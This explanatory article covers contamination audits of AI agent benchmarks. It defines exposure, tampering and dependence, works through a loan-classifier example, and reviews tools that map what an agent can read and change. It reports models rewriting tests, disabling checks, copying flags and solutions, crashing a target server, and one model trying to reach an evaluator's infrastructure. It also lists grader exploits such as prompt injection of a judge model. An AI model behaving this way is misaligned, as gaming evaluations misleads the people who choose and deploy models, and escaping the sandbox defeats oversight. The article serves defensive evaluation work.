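# Contamination Audits of AI Agent Evaluations: Detecting Agents That Have Seen or Altered the Answers

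## What an agent evaluation consists of and where contamination enters

A contamination audit checks whether an AI system earned its test score by doing the task, or got it by seeing the answers or altering the program that scores it. Machine learning has always required that test data be kept apart from training data, but AI agents make that rule much harder to keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight, adapting as it goes, using tools and acting on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or doing things on the web. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores on agent tests guide which models people choose, where they invest and what they deploy. A score that came from a leaked answer can therefore mislead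 many people who never see the test.

### From task files to a published score

An agent evaluation usually consists of a set of tasks, each with instructions, the files the agent will need and criteria for success. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many people run to compare systems.

An agent consists of a large language model and a scaffold. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The scaffold is the software that passes instructions to the model, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and keeps any notes the model will need later. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the agent harness and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A score reported for "the model" therefore also reflects the harness, so the label can be misleading.

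The agent works in an environment, typically an isolated computer with its own files, installed programs and permissions, and perhaps an internet connection. It reads the instructions, issues a command, sees the result and chooses the next command, often over many rounds. The transcript is the full record of the instructions, messages, tool calls and their results. It is better evidence of what the agent wrote than of what it achieved. In Anthropic's example, an agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

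An oracle then determines whether the result is right. It may be a reference answer, a suite of software tests, a grading program or a second model acting as judge. Anthropic calls it a "grader", *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses "outcome procedure", and *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) uses "evaluation oracle". Many oracles depend on test data, which are items that the evaluators hold back to measure performance, together with their labels (the correct answers). The tasks, files, tools, permissions, scaffold and oracle make up the evaluation set-up, and all of them affect the score.

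Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so before publishing a score, evaluators run each task several times and combine the results. The rule for combining them can change the score substantially. If an agent succeeds in a proportion *p* of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, while its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 3, these are about 98% and 42%. An auditor needs to know which rule produced the published score, because under the at-least-once rule, an agent that stumbles on the answer in a single attempt gets credit for the whole task.

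### Why tools change an old problem

In a question-answering evaluation, the evaluator sends the model a question and compares its reply with an answer key stored elsewhere. Unless the evaluator mistakenly puts the answer in the question, the model can only recall it from training data that included both the question and its answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call this data contamination, and it can inflate scores badly. But it happens before the test starts, and the model cannot read or change the answer key during the test.

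An agent can remember answers from training, but it can also search the web for them, open a file in which somebody left them, or edit the grader. *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations*, published by the US standards agency NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, distinguishes finding a solution during the run from having trained on it. An agent can find a solution during the run even when the benchmark is newer than the model, so writing new questions, the standard remedy for memorised answers, is not enough. Cutting off the internet is not enough either, because the environment itself may contain the answer, for example in a configuration file or the recorded history of a software project.

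Whether looking things up should count against an agent depends on what the evaluation is meant to represent. Under NIST's criterion, which seems right, it counts only if the information goes beyond both what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates. A programmer fixing a bug can read the manual, but not the fix that a colleague will write next month. An agent that finds that fix in the project's history is no longer showing how it would handle a new bug.

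An agent can also contaminate an evaluation by altering what the grader reads. Zheng and colleagues contrast static datasets, which pair fixed inputs with final outputs, with benchmarks that place an agent in a loop where its changes persist. In such a loop, a file that the agent modifies early in the run may be one that the grader reads at the end. A correct grader can therefore return a misleading score if the agent improperly influenced its inputs, and checking the grader's code for mistakes will not reveal this.

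Contamination here therefore has to mean any unintended contact between the agent and the oracle or test data that can change the score, whether the agent saw something or altered it. Test questions in the training data are only one example.

### Reward hacking and the preflight

This behaviour is usually called reward hacking, which means maximising the score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which software rewards a model for good results and the model learns to produce more of whatever the software rewards. If the reward has a loophole, training may teach the model to exploit it. People now also use the term when a finished model takes such a shortcut to the score in a test.

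*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, defines cheating as a model's exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators have implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. The definition does not require bad faith. NIST explains in the background to the same work that the question for measurement is whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent. Whether the model understood that it was doing so is a separate question that matters for other purposes.

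Reward hacking and contamination overlap but are not the same. A model that recites a solution from its training data has contaminated the result, even if nothing it did during the run looks like a hack. Reward hacking can also happen without contamination. If a grader awards marks for certain keywords, an agent might guess them and fill its essay with them without having seen or altered the marking scheme. The fault in that case is a weak grader, which better isolation would not fix.

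Evaluators can find some of these faults before any agent attempts the tasks. The preflight is the set of checks they make on an evaluation set-up before the scored runs begin, including any pilot runs, which are small unscored trials. These checks cover whether the tasks work and whether an agent could pass them without completing the work. One practical reason to check early is that, as Wang and colleagues observe, later monitoring can only catch a hack once it has happened. They also regard the available detectors as unreliable.

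The literature has no settled name for the preflight. Wang and colleagues write of "pre-release checks" and of scanning benchmarks for possible hacks "before execution". *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses "pre-release auditing" for an examination of the benchmark's own files. *EnvOS* (2026) uses "pre-run certification" for running scripted good and bad performances through the real environment and its scorer before any model takes the test. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a four-gate release train that begins with a leakage check. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) probably has the fullest sequence. Its "task validation and freeze" procedure tests each family of tasks against a known solution and against cases that should fail, looks for loopholes, runs a pilot with a model excluded from the scored comparison, and then freezes the set-up. The freeze matters because a check applies only to the version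 that was checked, and even a small later correction to a grading script can invalidate it.

### A loan-default classifier

In a hypothetical example, a lender has records of 10,000 past loans, half of which ended in default, and wants an agent to improve a classifier, a program that predicts from an application whether the borrower will default. The lender splits the records into 6,000 loans for training, 2,000 for validation (comparing versions during development) and 2,000 for the final test. The starting classifier correctly predicts the outcome of 1,400 of the 2,000 test loans, an accuracy of 70%. The agent's score is the number of percentage points it adds to this accuracy.

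The outline follows a credit-risk task from *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), in which the agent can edit the workspace that holds the data, the training script and the evaluation script. Atinafu and Cohen stress that the judge in such a task is itself code. The lender built the workspace for convenience, and nearly every part of it has a fault.

| Part of the set-up | Its proper use | What the agent could see or alter |
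|---|---|---|
| Training and validation files | Fitting the classifier and comparing versions | Loans that also appear in the test file, perhaps slightly changed, with their outcomes |
| Test file, with outcomes | Measuring accuracy once, at the end | The outcomes themselves, which it could read, train on or change |
| Evaluation script | Comparing predictions with outcomes | The calculation of accuracy; also the test score of every version it cares to try |
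| Results file | Carrying the final accuracy to the lender | The reported number |
| Experiment log and leftover files | Keeping notes during the run | Answers or scores from an earlier run |
| Internet connection | Installing software | A public copy of the loan records |
| The language model inside the agent | Writing and running code | Loan records it remembers from training |

The test file is there because the evaluation script needs it. A lender who notices the danger might instruct the agent not to open the file, but the agent would still be able to read it. If the agent does open it, the simplest "classifier" it could build would look up each test loan and return the recorded outcome. That classifier would score 100%, a gain of 30 points, but would be useless for new applicants.

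Other entries in the table involve no forbidden file. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways test information reaches a model in tasks of this kind. Records from the same source can fall on both sides of the split. For example, if a borrower has one loan in the training file and another in the test file, the agent can look up that borrower in the training file. Test records can also have near-copies among the training records, which a search for exact matches will miss. Finally, the information can come through the evaluator when an agent repeatedly scores new versions on the same test file.

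The last of these is less intuitive, so an example may help. Suppose the agent writes 100 versions of the classifier, each with the same true accuracy as the original, 70%. On 2,000 loans, the standard error of a measured accuracy is about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000), or roughly one percentage point. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 100 would be expected to score about 72.6%. The agent could then report a gain of more than 2.5 points without having improved the classifier or seen any of the outcomes. Real versions of one classifier tend to make similar errors, so the gain would normally be smaller, but not zero.

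### What the audit asks

Suppose the agent finishes and the lender records an accuracy of 78%, a gain of eight points. The table lists reasons for suspicion, which don't prove that the agent did anything wrong. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* that an opportunity to reach answers, a confirmed incident and an inflated score are separate claims, each needing its own evidence. An audit should examine each of these and also a fourth question, whether there was tampering.

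- **What could the agent reach?** The lender can answer this from the files, permissions and network settings, before the run. A missing record leaves the answer unknown. It does not show that the route was closed.
- **What did the agent reach?** An open test file is compatible with an honest run in which the agent never looked at it. The evidence has to come from that particular run, for example from its transcript or from a log of which files it opened.
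- **What did the agent change?** Here the lender needs to know whether the evaluation script, the test outcomes and the results file were still the originals when the score came out.
- **Did any of this affect the score?** The agent may have opened the test file and made no use of it. One informative check would be to try the finished classifier on 2,000 similar loans that were never in the workspace. An accuracy near 78% would suggest that the improvement is real, whatever the agent had looked at, while a fall to 71% would mean that most of the eight points did not carry over to new borrowers.

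## Seeing the oracle, altering it, and using what was seen

The lender whose agent reported 78% might discover that the agent opened the test file, that it edited the evaluation script, or that the gain depended on one of these actions. Each discovery calls for a different response, so an auditor needs a separate term for each.

Exposure means that the agent, or the model inside it, has had access to an answer or to test data. An unlocked file creates an opportunity for exposure, but exposure occurs only if something opens the file. The language model doesn't have to read the data. For example, the agent might write a training script that fits the classifier to the test loans. The submitted classifier has then learned from all 2,000 outcomes, even though the language model may not have seen any of them. Atinafu and Cohen's definition of leakage covers this case because it is based on which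 files the training procedure opens.

Tampering means changing the oracle, its inputs or its reported result in a way that alters something the evaluator meant to keep fixed. Examples include changing the evaluation script, the recorded outcomes or the figure that the script writes to the results file. Tampering doesn't include the changes an agent must make to submit its work, such as supplying the classifier's predictions as input to the oracle.

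A score depends on exposure or tampering if it would have been different without them. Let *S* be the recorded score and *S*₀ the score the same agent would have earned in the same conditions without the exposure or tampering. The size of the effect is *S* − *S*₀. Auditors have to estimate this difference because nobody can observe both scores for a single run.

In the loan example, suppose that an honest run would have produced an accuracy of 72%.

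| What the agent does | Exposure | Tampering | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints five rows of the test file to learn the column names, sees five outcomes and ignores them; the score is 72% | Yes | No | No |
| Adds the 2,000 test loans to the training data; the score is 90% | Yes | No | Yes, 18 points |
| Edits the evaluation script, without seeing any outcome, to skip 200 loans with no recorded income; the score is 74.4% | No | Yes | Yes, 2.4 points |
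| Makes the script report 95%, but the lender recalculates the score with a separate copy and records 72% | No | Yes | No |

The 74.4% figure is based on the assumption that the classifier was right about 1,440 of the 2,000 loans, but only 100 of the 200 without a recorded income. Skipping those 200 leaves 1,340 correct out of 1,800. Dependence requires exposure or tampering, because it is dependence on one of them, but it does not require both.

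### Attempts and successes

Agents often try to see or alter the oracle and fail. Atinafu and Cohen record a leakage attempt whenever the training code requests a test file, even if the system refuses, and a tampering attempt whenever the agent proposes a change to how the score is computed or reported. Neither count depends on the agent's intent.

NIST describes several strategies that never worked. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real faults in open-source software, some models rewrote the tests, but the grading system restores the originals before scoring. CVE-Bench requires an agent to break into a server through one specified vulnerability. Some models weakened a local copy of the server's code, which had no effect on the real target running on another machine. NIST's review of its transcripts suggests that such attempts are much more common than successes.

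The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found agents attempting to cheat in its cybersecurity tasks, where an agent has to find a hidden string, called a flag, while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis did so in some runs. The rates run from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates don't measure how far the scores were inflated. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation they publish, and to the best of their knowledge no model has successfully cheated in the published results.

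AISI uses "successfully" to mean that nobody caught the model, whereas NIST counts a cheat as successful if the agent used it to solve the task. If an agent copies a flag from the web and a reviewer later strikes out the result, the cheat counts as successful under NIST's definition but not under AISI's. Comparisons of the two bodies' rates need to account for this difference.

Failed attempts do not change a score, but they indicate what might happen in a less secure set-up. In one AISI evaluation, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and even ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. AISI thinks this could have worked if the infrastructure had been less well built.

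### How the existing vocabularies divide the ground

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, divide cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to score highly without doing the intended task. NIST distinguishes both from training-data contamination. Atinafu and Cohen use "evaluator tampering" for changes to the code that computes or reports the score, and "train/test leakage" for access to held-out data during training.

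Atinafu and Cohen use "training" to mean the training of the classifier that the agent builds during the run, while CAISI uses it to mean the training of the language model, which finished before the run began. The definitions apply to a few events as follows.

| Event | CAISI's term | Atinafu and Cohen's term | Exposure or tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model recalls loan records from its own training | Training-data contamination | None | Exposure |
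| The agent finds the loan outcomes on a public website | Solution contamination | None; they log only files in the workspace | Exposure |
| The agent's training script reads the test file | Solution contamination | Train/test leakage | Exposure |
| The agent rewrites the evaluation script | Grader gaming | Evaluator tampering | Tampering |
| The agent crashes a server that it should have entered through a specified flaw | Grader gaming | None | Neither |

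The last event comes from CVE-Bench, which accepted an unresponsive server as one proof of a break-in. Some models overloaded the server to make it stop responding. They did not see an answer or alter the grader. They changed the server's state, as the task asked, but not by the required method. The fault was in the oracle, which could not distinguish between the two methods.

CAISI's category of grader gaming covers both tampering and exploiting a weak oracle, which is reasonable for finding misleading scores. An auditor who has to recommend a repair needs to separate the two, because isolating a weak grader does not fix it. The distinction between exposure and tampering also matters in practice, since Atinafu and Cohen found that a defence against either one gave no protection against the other.

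Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, uses the narrower term "search-time contamination" for cases where an agent's search finds a source containing the test question, or a near-copy, together with its answer. A later program release that contains the fix is solution contamination, but it may not fit this definition because the release need not mention the test question.

### Who brought the agent and the answer together

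None of these terms identifies who caused the contact. It may have been the agent, the developer of its scaffold, the author of the benchmark or the company that trained the model.

The *Leaderboard Integrity Update* for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical computing tasks with a public leaderboard, sets different penalties for misconduct by models and by submitters. A model that exploits a loophole, most often by finding a solution online, is reward hacking and scores zero on that trial. A submitter who alters the benchmark to favour an agent, or gives the agent task-specific information, is cheating, and the maintainers take down the whole submission.

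The maintainers removed two agents for supplying answers. Pilot, from the company QuantFlow, uploaded each task's test folder during set-up. QuantFlow attributed this to an accident in adapting its own testing code, and the maintainers invited it to resubmit. OB-1, from OpenBlock, carried encrypted solutions inside its program, and OpenBlock has apologised publicly. An accident seems possible for Pilot and hard to imagine for OB-1, but the effect on the measurement is the same because both scaffolds held material that the agent should not have had.

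ForgeCode is harder to classify. Its agent begins each task by writing a file of instructions for itself. The maintainers report that in several trials the agent downloaded the solution and put it in that file, so the model started the main part of the task with the solution in its instructions. They treated this as reward hacking and rescored those trials to zero, but left the rest of the submission in place. The research group DebugML, which searches collections of transcripts with a tool called Meerkat, instead classes ForgeCode with the scaffolds that supplied answers to their models. Both descriptions may be partly right, because the developer designed the step that writes the file, but the model may have decided what to fetch for it. Assigning responsibility would require knowing whether the developer's code or the model issued the download.

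DebugML also includes among these scaffolds one that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project, used for USA Computing Olympiad problems. HAL's page for the scaffold, *USACO Episodic + Semantic*, lists 12 models that ran through it. Even when all the models share a leak, it generally makes the comparison between them unfair. Suppose that one model can solve 60% of the problems unaided and another 30%, and that a scaffold supplies a usable answer to a random 40% of the problems. The first model will score 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76% and the second 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18 because the weaker model needed help on more problems.

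Benchmark authors and evaluators cause contact when they leave answers in the environment, as the lender did with its test file. CAISI found that agents had discovered a flag in the configuration file of a task from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions. When the model remembers an answer from its training, neither the agent's conduct during the run nor the scaffold is at fault, and the model's developer may not have known that the benchmark was in the training data.

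Submitters can also gain an advantage without any contamination. OB-1's original entry on the first version of Terminal-Bench gave the agent different time limits from the other entries. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) objected that a leaderboard is useful only to the extent that it evaluates each entry equally. OpenBlock reran the agent with the correct limits, and it returned to first place.

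### Cases near the boundary

Public documentation is the easiest case to judge. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* treats consulting software manuals and "cheat sheets" as legitimate, as well as using an online database of factorised numbers in cryptography challenges. These aids may raise the score considerably, but they are not contamination unless the evaluator meant to test the agent without them.

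A later version of the same software can reveal the answer if it contains the fix for the bug that the agent is supposed to repair. NIST found OpenAI's o3 reading such versions, sometimes directly from the project's website and sometimes after installing the newest release. The agent had internet access so that it could install software, so an auditor can't tell from the install command alone whether the contact was improper and has to check what the agent did with the package. Exposure can also be partial. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 searched a project's history and found a future change to tests related to its bug, though NIST found no run in which it viewed the official solution. The change was useful information, but finding it doesn't show that the score was affected.

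Unlike Pilot's tests, tests that the task deliberately leaves visible do not contaminate a result when the agent reads them, because the evaluator meant the agent to see them. An agent can still misuse visible tests by writing code that handles only the values they check. The code then passes the unaltered tests, but the bug remains. In a related case, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and it disabled the check instead. This was not tampering in the sense used here, because the check was part of the program under repair and not of the oracle. CAISI suggests adding tests that the agent has not seen, which would strengthen the oracle.

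Guessing involves no contact with the oracle. In its Cybench review, NIST saw every model try to guess flags from the wording of the challenge, always without success. Whether such guesses are a threat depends on the number of plausible answers. If a flag were three words in order, each from a list of 20 suggested by the challenge, there would be 20³ = 8,000 possibilities, and 100 different guesses would have a 1.25% chance of including the right one. If it were eight random characters from an alphabet of 16, there would be about 4.3 billion possibilities. A successful guess would still make the score misleading, but a longer flag or a limit on submissions would address the problem. If the agent had narrowed the possibilities by reading the grading code, that would count as exposure.

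### Simulated users who reveal too much

Some evaluations include a second language model that plays a customer or colleague, and an agent may get the answer by asking it. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues, 2026) studies this in tasks where an agent turns a request into a database query. A request to "list the top earners" leaves open how many people to list and what counts as earnings. The agent should ask, and the simulated user should answer as a real one would. If the agent asks only how many people to list, and the simulated user also gives the definition of earnings and the name of the right column, the agent has received information it did not ask for.

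They call the simulated user an "oracle" and the program that marks the query a "verifier", so their term "oracle leakage" refers to the user's disclosures. They define it by comparison with a perfect user. If *J*(π; *O*) is the success rate of an agent that asks questions according to policy π and talks to simulated user *O*, and *O*\* is the perfect user, then

leakage = *J*(π; *O*) − *J*(π; *O*\*).

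If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks with the simulated user and would succeed on 62% with the perfect one, leakage accounts for eight percentage points of its success rate. The simulated user can leak information in two ways. It may treat a question as addressing an ambiguity that the question did not address, or it may reveal more than the answer to the ambiguities that the question did address.

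Calculating the leakage directly would require people to hold all the conversations again, which is expensive, so Ghoroghchian and colleagues use substitutes. To check for excessive answers, they replace the simulated user's replies with reference replies and keep the rest of the process fixed. They prove that the resulting change in success is close to the true leakage if mistakes in matching questions to ambiguities alter the conversations only slightly. To check the matching, they show the agent a request from a different task and count how many ambiguities its irrelevant questions still resolve.

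In the check on matching, a simulated user built on Qwen3-14B credited such misdirected questions with 9.9% of the ambiguities on one dataset, while one built on Gemma-3-27B credited them with 70.9%. Agents succeeded 69.3% of the time with the Gemma user and 57.7% with the Qwen user. The comparison does not isolate how much of that difference came from leakage, but it is a good reason to be cautious about high success rates obtained with a lenient simulated user.

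When the simulated user could read the reference query, the measured leakage through excessive answers rose by up to 7.1 percentage points, although there was no detectable change on one dataset. The remedy is to give the simulated user only the facts a real user would know and to keep the reference query for the verifier. An agent exposed in this way has done nothing improper, since its job was to ask questions.

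### Is looking something up cheating?

The argument that a score won through unintended access is invalid has four premises.

1. Evaluators use the score to support a claim about how the agent will perform in some setting outside the test.
2. The score supports that claim only if the agent earned it by means that the setting would also offer.
3. In this run, the agent had information that the setting would not offer.
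4. Without that information, the score would have been different.

The score therefore does not support the claim, at least at face value. A parallel argument covers tampering, replacing the information with the power to alter the score. CAISI's *Background* calls the concern in the first two premises external validity, meaning whether a result generalises beyond the study. The third premise is a finding of exposure and the fourth a finding of dependence, so an auditor who shows only that an agent opened a file still has to show dependence.

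The usual objection to forbidding lookups is that working programmers look things up all the time, so the test measures a skill nobody needs. This objection is stronger than it may appear, because a sensible programmer who finds a bug in an old version of a library will first check whether a newer version has fixed it. SWE-bench Verified evaluators count this as cheating when an agent does it, even though it may save the agent's employer a day's work.

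The benchmark uses an old bug to stand in for a new one, which would have no later version to consult. An agent that finds the newer version has shown a real and useful skill, but this can make its score invalid because the benchmark is meant to measure a different skill. If the test were about keeping a company's software up to date, finding the newer version could be the correct solution.

I̶n̶ practice, enforcing this has a cost.

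CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline, which prevents agents from looking up later fixes but also from reading online manuals. Its scores may therefore understate what an agent could do under ordinary working conditions. For cybersecurity tasks, CAISI lets agents install software and visit a list of approved websites, and it acknowledges that full internet access may be necessary or most realistic for some tasks.

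The reply also depends on somebody having specified the setting in advance. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran it without. It had found no clear preferred configuration in the benchmark's documentation. If the rules are settled only after the scores are in, an evaluator can excuse a lookup by a favoured model and condemn the same lookup by a rival. Even without favouritism, vague rules distort comparisons, because a model that interprets them strictly will do worse than one that interprets them loosely.

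CAISI's own instructions had been too strict on one benchmark and too loose on another. On CVE-Bench they barred agents from seeking additional details of the vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. The new rule permits that but forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. On Cybench the instructions had not told agents to avoid online walkthroughs. AISI defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or that the rules explicitly disallow, so under its definition it is debatable whether an agent that read a walkthrough cheated. CAISI's definition is based on the evaluator's intent and leaves less room for doubt. The difference hardly matters for scoring, because a flag copied from a walkthrough is no evidence of hacking skill, even if nobody told the agent not to look.

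## Mapping what the agent can read and change before the run

The static part of the preflight examines the set-up without executing anything. It produces a reachability map, which lists everything that contains an answer or affects the score and notes whether the agent can read each item, change it, or both.

### Drawing the map

The auditor first lists everything the agent can read or change. The list should include files, as well as services such as a database the agent can query or a server from which it installs software. It should also include messages, which are easy to overlook, such as the task prompt, the error text from a crashed script, and any score the agent receives during the run.

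Next, the auditor marks what the agent can read and write, based on its actual permissions rather than its instructions. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) sorts every resource into three classes. Public materials are open to the agent. Evaluation inputs exist only where the tests run. Hidden materials, such as expected answers, never leave the trusted side. A separate class for evaluation inputs is useful because the program that runs the agent's finished work needs those inputs but doesn't need the answers.

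The auditor then works backwards from the score. In the loan example, the lender copies a number from the results file. The evaluation script wrote that number after loading the classifier, running it on the test loans and comparing its predictions with the recorded outcomes. Wang and colleagues recommend asking "what if the agent controlled this?" about every input that a scorer reads. This reveals items that the inventory missed. One is the set of software libraries that the evaluation script imports, since the agent can install libraries in the same workspace. Another is the saved classifier, since some file formats for trained models can run code when opened. The lender's script may therefore be executing the agent's code while it has the outcomes in memory. Zheng and colleagues saw graders open agents' work in this way often enough to propose it as a new category of fault.

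Finally, the auditor removes whatever access the task does not need.

| Item | Agent's present access | What the task needs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation loans | Read, write | Read | Make them read-only; keep all of a borrower's loans on one side of the split |
| Test loans and outcomes | Read, write | Nothing | Move them out of the workspace |
| Evaluation script | Read, write, run | A way to score validation loans | Supply a validation-only script; keep the real one elsewhere |
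| Saved classifier | Write | Write | Run it in a fresh environment that has the test applications but no outcomes |
| Results file | Write | Nothing | Let the oracle write it, outside the workspace |
| Software libraries | Install, change | Install | Score with the lender's own copies |
| Old experiment log | Read, write | An empty log | Delete the earlier entries |
| Internet | Open | A package server | Allow that server only |
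| Task prompt | Read | Read | Search it for answers |

With these changes, the classifier passes only a list of 2,000 yes-or-no predictions to the oracle. The agent's code could take over the classifier's environment and still find no outcomes there. The language model may also have memorized the loan records during training. That fault was on the lender's original list but is missing here because no permission governs it.

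Zheng and colleagues automated this kind of trace. Their system, BenchShield, models the set-up as a graph whose nodes are files and programs and whose links are operations such as reading, writing and submitting. It then spreads four labels along the links: agent control, protected information, failure and stale state. The system reports any route by which the protected information label reaches the agent or the agent control label reaches the source of the score. If the failure label reaches an accepted result, the grader can pass a run that crashed. The method deliberately overstates the danger, since a link shows only what could happen. It also checks that at least one legitimate route to a solution remains, because removing too much access would make the task impossible.

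Zheng and colleagues estimated how much removing access achieves, using 178 task packages with 419 episodes of reward hacking that human annotators had confirmed. For each of six protective measures, they assessed which episodes it would have made impossible on its own. Running the grader in a separate environment, with one declared channel for the agent's work, was the most effective by a wide margin. For each of four kinds of fault (visible answers, grading files the agent can change, undeclared files entering the grading, and scores from an untrusted source), it removed the problem from 82–95% of the packages that had it. An agent account without administrator rights removed roughly half of the first two kinds. Blocking the network removed only 2%. No measure had any effect on graders that treat a crash as a pass, or on success criteria too weak for the task, because those faults lie in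 how the grader interprets a result. Most shortcuts in this collection used local files, so the network figure would probably be much higher for tasks whose answers are on the web.

### BenchJack and its checklist

Mapping what an agent can read and change by hand is slow for every new benchmark, but checklists help. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* includes one, and reports that faults in tasks or scoring can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms. τ-bench, one of the benchmarks in that study, counted empty responses as successes.

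Wang and colleagues traced reported cases of reward hacking to eight classes of design fault, then built an automated auditor, BenchJack, to search for them. The last column of the table lists the benchmarks on which each fault was a main reason BenchJack could score highly without doing the tasks.

| Class | Design fault | Typical remedy | Main fault on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment | Grade outside the agent's environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
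| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach reference answers | Keep answers off the agent's files and off public sites | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text that the agent supplied | Parse it strictly as data | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Prompt injection of a judge | A judging model may take the agent's answer for instructions | Mark off the answer; require a structured verdict | None |
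| Weak string matching | A long answer passes because it contains the right word | Match short answers exactly | WebArena |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | Some scoring paths skip the real check | Confirm that every path checks content | MLE-bench |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes a report that the agent could have written | Recompute the result from a trusted source | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
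| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't require | Grant only what each task needs | None |

The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues use SWE-bench Verified to illustrate isolation failure in one place and list it under untrusted output in another. Both descriptions fit, because its grader relies on a test report from a container that the agent's patch can influence. Excessive permissions seldom break a benchmark on their own, but they make the other faults worse. A few of the faults are surprisingly simple. The public repository for NetArena, a test of network management, contained the questions and all 5,000 reference answers for one of its applications. In MLE-bench, where agents enter past machine-learning competitions, a crash in the scoring code produced a missing score, which later code did not treat as a failure.

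The Agent-Eval Checklist turns the classes into 30 yes-or-no items: six on isolation, four on handling the agent's output, five on judging models, five on scoring, three on evaluation logic, five on permissions and two on adversarial testing. Some concern arithmetic, such as the item that forbids dropping crashed tasks from the denominator. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and another 20 crash, leaving out the crashes raises its score from 40% to 50%. Another item covers whether the grader calls the validation functions it imports. A few items cannot be answered by reading, since they require running a null agent or a trial attack on the whole set-up.

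BenchJack is a coding agent that follows a fixed procedure. During reconnaissance, it finds the scoring code, the task files and every point at which the agent's output enters the grader, and lists all task identifiers. It then scans for each of the eight classes of fault and records the file, line, severity and affected tasks for every fault it finds. Conventional code scanners help with this, but they are poor at spotting logical errors. In the last stage, BenchJack writes a demonstration designed to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The demonstration must start the benchmark in the official way and use an ordinary scaffold, and it must not change the benchmark's files before the evaluation begins. It may use only information and actions available to a model in a real run. The demonstration makes the audit more convincing because a score is much easier to verify than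 an opinion about code.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total, covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and other work. It produced a working demonstration on all ten and near-perfect scores on nine, without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, a mixed collection, the demonstration worked on every database task but not on all the others. BenchJack also recorded 219 distinct faults, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The count is therefore a poor measure of the danger, since one shared container can matter more than dozens of faults in single tasks.

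Neither number measures contamination in published scores. A demonstration shows only that contamination is possible. Many of the 219 faults are scan findings that no demonstration tested, and Wang and colleagues do not report what share of them a human reviewer would confirm.

*Fake Scores, Real Consequences* describes an earlier audit of 13 benchmarks that confirmed 45 faults, also using working demonstrations as the test. In one example, a Terminal-Bench task asks for fast C code, but its tests check that the C functions exist without ever calling them. The audit system detected all 50 issues in a catalogue of known faults only after its developers had repeatedly improved it against that catalogue, so the result is little help in estimating how many new faults it would miss.

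Zheng and colleagues tested BenchJack's scan on shortcuts that agents had actually taken. Across three benchmarks, the scan recovered the complete chain of faults behind 23–94% of the shortcuts, compared with 77–100% for BenchShield. Both ranges pool five attempts per task. The comparison isn't neutral, because Zheng and colleagues designed BenchShield, had to translate BenchJack's findings into their own categories, and switched off the demonstration stage. Still, the 23% came from Terminal-Bench 3, the most varied of the three benchmarks, which suggests that a fixed list of fault patterns works poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

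### Why repairs held on some benchmarks

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent patch each benchmark against the demonstration that had beaten it. After almost every patch, the original demonstration scored close to zero. But when they ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, BenchJack found another exploit.

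The four successes were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks on each remained exploitable, and none did on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues attribute this to good original design, with strong isolation, deterministic scoring and strict parsing of the agent's output. Where the agent and the grader share an environment, a patch closes only one path between them. The agent may still be able to influence the test runner, its configuration, the libraries it loads or the report it writes, for example through files that survive a reset. Listing forbidden files can't fix this, because the agent can use any path the list misses.

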